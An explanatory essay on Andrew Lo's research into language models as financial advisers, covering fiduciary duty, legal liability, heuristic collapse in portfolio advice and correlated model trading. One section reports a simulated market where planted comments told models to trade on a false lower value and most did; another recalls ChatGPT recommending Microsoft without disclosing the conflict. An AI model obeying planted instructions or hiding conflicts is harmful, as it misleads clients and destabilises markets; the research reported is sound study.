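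Human advisers have a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and put the client's interests first. An adviser can breach it through carelessness, such as never asking about a client's debts, or through disloyalty, such as recommending a fund because it pays a commission. In *Can AI replace financial advisors?*, a 2025 article in *Fortune*, Fore gives an example involving AI, in which ChatGPT suggested investing in Microsoft without mentioning that Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI.

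Nay (2023) suggested holding language models to this standard before Lo did. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, he imagines a client who tells an AI adviser to maximise her wealth for retirement. The adviser takes wild risks, because a small chance of a fortune raises the average outcome. Its designers rewrite the goal, and the next version makes the client rich on paper, with assets she cannot sell without collapsing their price. Nay argues that a legal standard such as fiduciary duty covers many situations that nobody thought to list. To see whether models could recognise the standard, he tested them on thousands of examples drawn from US court opinions. OpenAI's latest model at the time got 78 per cent right, while one from 2020 got 27 per cent, which was worse than guessing. But a model that recognises a breach in a court case may still commit one when an employer's instructions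 encourage it.

Lo now plans to build an AI fiduciary. Woods (2026) reports in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo* that Lo intends to train it on all US laws, regulations and court cases involving financial ethics. Lo calls this material a "fossil record" of how bad actors have tried to exploit clients. Separate modules would supply empathy, humility (knowing when it lacks the information to answer) and fairness. He plans to release the model to the public for free.

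The project is intended for people with too little money to interest the big financial firms. Lo explained in Harvard Griffin GSAS's *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?* that their problems are usually simpler, and that a little advice early in life can make a large difference by retirement. Financial institutions are helping because the project does not compete for their customers and they can build on the resulting models. His partners therefore have a commercial interest in it, even if the public version is free.

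The project also covers legal questions. In November 2026, Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* highlighted their paper *My Co-Pilot, My Friend*. The paper compares language models with older robo-advisers on the duties of care and loyalty, and proposes research on compliance modules and on rules that regulators and developers would design together.

### Forecasts and warnings

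In March 2024 Lo and Ross had "no doubt" that the models available then could give mediocre but acceptable financial advice. In 2025 Lo told *Fortune* that it was "quite dangerous" to seek legal, financial or medical advice from AI.

On 22 July 2025, Bloomberg's *MIT's Andrew Lo sees AI ready to run your money* reported his prediction that within five years language models would be technically capable of making real investment decisions for clients. He attached conditions about regulation and extra layers of protection, and thought Wall Street was right to be cautious. The article opens with ChatGPT advising Lo to sell his shares in Moderna. He kept them and the price then plunged, though one correct call is not evidence that ChatGPT is skilled at investing.

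In February 2026, Lo told the *Wall Street Journal* that the AI that people were using "can be dangerous", especially for users unaware of its biases and errors, according to an MIT News summary. On 22 June 2026, Woods quoted Lo's reply to the question of whether language models have our back: "no, not yet". Lo added that letting AI agents invest independently would be "a bad mistake at this time", but that he believed it would eventually happen.

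These statements mostly fit together, because the July 2025 forecast is about what models will be able to do by 2030, while the warnings are about relying on them now. "Not yet" also reflects the unsettled question of legal responsibility. A model could pass every technical test in 2030 and still be a poor choice of adviser if nobody was accountable for its mistakes. The forecast will be hard to judge, though, because Lo did not say how to test whether a model had the capability.

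Two of his other remarks are harder to reconcile with the rest. In July 2025 he looked forward to agents making decisions for people "in an automated fashion", but he later told the Harvard audience that the future of AI in finance would not be "completely automated AI bots making decisions on our behalf". He may mean that such agents will exist without taking over the industry. He expects AI to handle or support about 80 per cent of advisers' work and people to do the rest. He also said of GPT-5.2 that personalised advice was "close, if not already there", which fits poorly with the heuristic collapse that he and Ross found in chatbots' advice.

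### Who answers for bad advice?

Lo's main legal argument is that a language model's duty to the client "has no teeth" because the model cannot suffer punishment. A human adviser who betrays a client may face fines, lawsuits and sometimes prison. Lo told the Harvard audience that "right now, there is no legal liability" and that lawmakers had yet to write a fiduciary doctrine for AI.

Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, dated April 2026, that courts can act without waiting for them. The duty would fall on the company that provides the AI to the user. Whether it applied would depend on how the company designed and marketed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation and how far users relied on it. The case would be strong for a chatbot sold as a financial adviser and weaker for a general chatbot that a user merely treats as an expert. The duty would forbid kickbacks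 and require competence in what the company built the system to do. A company could not use standard terms of service to avoid it.

Lo is right that nobody can imprison a model, but that does not make the duty unenforceable. Knight Capital's software could not suffer either, yet the firm that ran it lost its capital and its independence. Lo worries that a broker might instruct a model to favour products that pay commissions. In that case the broker has made the disloyal choice and should be penalised. Lo comes close to accepting this when he says that the law treats corporations as persons and that liability ultimately rests with humans.

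Lo and Marks mainly disagree over whether existing law reaches the makers of general-purpose chatbots, and Lo's caution has some support. Marks describes what courts could do, and he acknowledges that an earlier proposal to make digital platforms "information fiduciaries" shaped academic debate for over a decade but never took hold in law. He thinks it failed because platforms lacked the defined purpose and the trust that AI advisers cultivate. That is plausible, but a customer who has lost money today cannot count on a judge to agree.

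Lo's free adviser would be a difficult case under either view. If a bank offered it to customers, Marks's argument would put the duty on the bank. If people downloaded the software and ran it themselves, there might be no company between them and the model to hold responsible. Training the model on every financial court case could make its advice more loyal, but would not give a badly advised user anyone to sue.

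## What have Lo's experiments with language models found?

In 2026 Lo published two experiments on language models. In April he and Ross tested them as advisers to individual clients, and in September he and four colleagues tested them as traders sharing a market. In both, the researchers looked for faults that no single answer would reveal, however sensible it seemed, such as giving almost every client the same recommendation or making the same trade as thousands of other programs at the same moment.

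### How one answer came to decide the portfolio

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients and asked four OpenAI models to build a portfolio for each. The profiles included age, income, savings, debt, dependants, time horizon, investment experience and stated risk tolerance. The models chose from 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, and set the percentage to put in each.

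Ross and Lo measured which facts about the clients changed the answers, rather than whether the answers were right, because nobody knows the correct portfolio for any of these clients. In real life, older clients tend to have more savings, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is responding to age or to savings. Ross and Lo therefore chose values for age, income and savings that were almost uncorrelated.

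They then fitted a simpler model to imitate each language model. In most cases, the simpler model can be pictured as a set of decision trees. A tree might first separate aggressive clients from the rest, then split each group by age, and so on, until the clients in each group receive similar allocations. Some splits reduce the scatter in allocations much more than others. Each client fact's share of the predictive weight comes from adding up the reductions from splits on that fact.

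Risk tolerance carried 88 per cent of the weight in GPT-4o's allocation to shares. Ross and Lo call this heavy reliance on one factor heuristic collapse. The table gives the weight of risk tolerance for each model, with and without web search.

| Model | Shares | Shares, with search | Bonds | Bonds, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
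| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |

Ross and Lo give the range as 57 to 88 per cent for most models, and say that GPT-5.4 used the facts more evenly. Their detailed results put GPT-5.4 Mini below that range too. The collapse is therefore severe in GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, and milder in the others, though risk tolerance was still the most important fact for shares and bonds in every model.

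Web search helped unevenly. The models rarely searched unless Ross and Lo required it. Required searches cut the weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's cash allocation from 82 to 42 per cent, but raised its weight in GPT-5.4 Mini's share allocation. Ross and Lo write that search made GPT-4o's share allocation 16 per cent more concentrated on a few facts. That looks like a slip, since the figures in their appendix imply that concentration fell by about that much. Search made portfolios more diversified, but made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client.

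Heavy reliance on one fact is not always a fault. Whether a client was saving for education largely decided how much went into tax-advantaged accounts, as it should, because one of those accounts was a college savings plan. There is even a respectable argument for relying on risk tolerance. In the simplest textbook theory, which Robert Merton published in 1969, the best fraction of wealth to hold in shares is

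(μ − r) / (γσ²),

where μ − r is the return expected from shares above the interest rate, σ² is their variance and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. If shares are expected to earn 5 percentage points above the interest rate with a volatility of 20 per cent, an investor with γ = 2 should hold 62.5 per cent in shares and one with γ = 5 should hold 25 per cent. Age and income do not appear.

But the formula also leaves out wages, debts and the chance of suddenly needing cash. Suitability rules require advisers to consider a client's capacity to bear losses as well as willingness. A 70-year-old with large debts may be as willing to take risks as a 30-year-old with none, but much less able to recover from a crash. The formula also assumes that somebody knows γ, and a questionnaire answer is a poor measure of it.

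### The same client on another day

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) followed up this last problem. In a US survey that asked people the same risk question twice, two years apart, 41 per cent changed their answer. Bakshi and colleagues asked seven newer models for advice for 800 of these households, once with each answer and with all other details fixed. The recommended percentage in shares moved by 10 to 16 points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for households that had changed their answer. Sending an identical prompt twice moved it by about 4 points at most.

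The newer models still relied heavily on this one answer. When the researchers set a client's rating to 0 out of 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any of 100 households, whatever their age or wealth. With a rating of 10, the models recommended about 85 per cent in shares for clients under 40 and about 55 per cent for those over 60, but wealth made little difference.

Asking clients about changed answers was a simple remedy that worked well. In a scripted test, changing a client's answer by one level moved the advice by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser asked about the change and the client said it was a mistake, the difference shrank to 1.9 points. Clients who confirmed the change still received different advice. Real clients will not always reply so clearly, but asking did better than warning the models that such answers are unreliable. The warning raised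 the recommended allocation to shares from 4 per cent to 22 per cent for people who had refused all risk.

A 2026 conference paper, *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, describes tests in which irrelevant cues changed which investments GPT models recommended, even though the models' estimates of the odds stayed close to correct.

### A more favourable verdict

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) assessed GPT-5.2, the model whose sympathetic manner had impressed Lo, more favorably. They asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and request advice on spending and investing, as they would with a chatbot. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

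The researchers simulated 1,000 working lives and retirements, starting at age 22. Each year, every simulated person sent the model a prompt written by someone in similar circumstances, with the figures updated. A second model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then randomly set the person's pay, employment and investment returns for the year.

An earlier version of the study, which Choukhmane and colleagues posted in March 2026, compares the results with the survey respondents' own finances. A third of respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial assets. Under the model's advice, almost everyone would own shares, mainly through diversified funds, and nearly all would have more than $10,000 by age 30. Choukhmane found this surprising, according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for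 financial advice* (2026), because nobody had designed the models to optimise financial decisions. Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

The advice was weaker on finer points. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half and so did their spending, even when they had savings to draw on. About 31 per cent of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 per cent. A longer prompt that supplied full financial details and referred to lifetime planning reduced both problems. But when a rise in share prices made a portfolio riskier, the model still usually did not advise rebalancing it.

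The model also recommended more shares when the researchers labelled the same prompt as coming from a man rather than a woman. The label accounted for about a third of the gap between the advice men and women received, and differences in what they wrote accounted for the rest.

These findings are compatible with heuristic collapse, because the two tests measure different things. Ross and Lo compared the advice given to different clients, while Choukhmane and colleagues compared the advice with people's present behaviour and with economic theory. An adviser who told everybody to build an emergency fund and buy an index fund would fail Ross and Lo's test but do fairly well on the other, since many people have done neither. Ross and Lo also gave the models a full profile, as a regulated firm would, whereas the survey respondents often left out the facts that Ross and Lo wanted the models to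 use.

The favourable result also assumes that people follow the advice every year for life, so it is better evidence about the quality of the advice than about how the people who asked for it would fare.

### Why a crowd of models may not average out

Suppose a share is worth $120 and sells for $100. A trader who sees the gap should buy, which pushes the price towards $120. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call this the corrective part of the trader's behaviour and estimate it by regression. If a model typically buys 1.2 shares for each dollar of gap, the corrective part of its order here is 24 shares. If it actually buys 30, the other 6 are non-corrective behaviour, meaning the part not explained by the gap between price and true value. These 6 need not be a mistake, as they might reflect a recent price trend or an analyst's opinion.

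If traders' non-corrective orders are independent, one trader's extra purchases will tend to cancel another's extra sales. Let σ² be the variance of each trader's non-corrective behaviour and ρ the correlation between any two traders. An average over N traders contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, all divided by N², so

Var = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not, so the total cannot fall below the second term. Lo's megafund has the same weakness, because adding drugs does not help if they all depend on one theory.

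Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The formula then gives these values:

| Number of models | Variance with this correlation | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

Averaging eight models leaves about four times as much variance as averaging eight independent traders. Adding more models never makes the average steadier than that of about two independent traders.

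### Do better models agree more?

To test this, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 invented market situations that varied in price gap, trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each situation, removed the corrective part and measured how strongly the remainders correlated for each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was stronger for pairs with higher scores on general ability tests. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect.

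If that is right, asking banks to buy their models from different companies would do little to make the market safer. Firms and regulators would also have opposing interests, since each firm wants the best model available but the market needs variety.

The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be. Each model belongs to six pairs, so one unusual model can affect almost a third of the data, and an ordinary regression treats the pairs as independent. The finding about companies is weaker still. The paper's main text says the test used seven models, but its appendix lists eight, two from each of four companies. Any seven of those eight include only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out a substantial effect.

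Capability is also hard to rank, since GPT-5.4 Nano comes second from bottom on one of the two ability measures and third from top on the other. Weaker models may answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with other models even if stronger models had no special tendency to reason alike.

This result also does not fully support the paper's title. The floor is ρσ², the correlation times the variance, so it rises with capability only if the correlation grows faster than the variance shrinks. Ross and colleagues explain this, but they report a single variance for all the models and do not show how it changes with capability.

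### Two simulated markets

Ross and colleagues next put language models into a simulated market for one asset. The asset's true value began at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. The other traders bought and sold at random. The models' inputs were the price, its recent history, their own holdings and a slightly noisy estimate of the true value.

The price stayed closer to the true value as the researchers replaced more of the random traders with language models. When models did all the trading, the average gap was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it placed the smallest orders for a given gap. In a thinner market, where each order moves the price further, smaller orders might have been an advantage.

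Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) offer independent support in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*. Their language models also priced an asset near its fundamental value, in a type of market that economists have long used to study human traders. But the simulation gave Ross and colleagues' models an estimate of the asset's value, so their result shows that the models can act on good information, which is easier than finding it.

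In the second simulation, every model read the same eight comments in each round. When the comments were ordinary and mixed, every order moved the price in the right direction. In the hostile version, all eight comments said that the estimate of true value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told the models to trade on a lower figure. If the true value had just risen to $120 while the price was still $100, a model that followed the comments would put the value at about $92 to $96 and sell when it should buy.

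When language models did all the trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's moved the price in the right direction.

This shows that the models will follow bad instructions planted in the news they read, which is a serious weakness in a trading program. It is poor evidence that greater capability caused the failure, since a crude program that followed the same instruction would have failed too. The simulation also does not show whether a mixture of models would do better, because each market contained only one kind.

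Real markets also have traders who could profit by betting against the models. Under Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis, such traders should appear and the losers should eventually leave, but the simulation allowed neither. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a market with one asset and no strategic adaptation is a simplification. They ran each version only three to five times.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. If correlation rises with capability, these models should agree with one another even more, so repeating the 64-situation test on them would be a useful check.

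### Replies and follow-up work

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding studies with language models and found that the models herded less than people had. Both results can be true, because herding in those studies means copying others' choices, while models with similar training can reach the same decision without seeing each other's choices.

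*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a mutual fund, and found that language models held differing beliefs, which made their behaviour less coordinated. This result is harder to reconcile with the findings of Ross and colleagues, so how closely models agree may depend on the decision they face. However, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that newer models also reacted together to false news in a simulated market.

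In the most direct follow-up, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI advisers managing clients' money across 20 shares, using the correlation of 0.48 from Ross and colleagues. Similar opinions led the advisers to crowd into the same individual shares but did not make market-wide selling worse. That selling came mainly from automatic rules that cut risk when volatility rose or a client's losses passed a limit, much as risk limits forced funds to sell in August 2007.

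Using more AI companies had almost no effect on these sell-offs. Varying the rules between clients, spreading sales over several days and adding a circuit breaker together reduced the worst of them by 63 per cent. Using more companies did help when false information reached only one company's models. The market then fell by about 1 per cent when that company served 80 per cent of clients, and by 0.2 per cent when it was one of ten equal competitors. If the false information reached every company's models, the number of companies made little difference.

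The advisers in Kohli's simulation follow formulas and do not consult a language model. The simulation can show what would happen if models agreed as closely as Ross and colleagues found, but the estimate of that agreement still comes from the same seven models.
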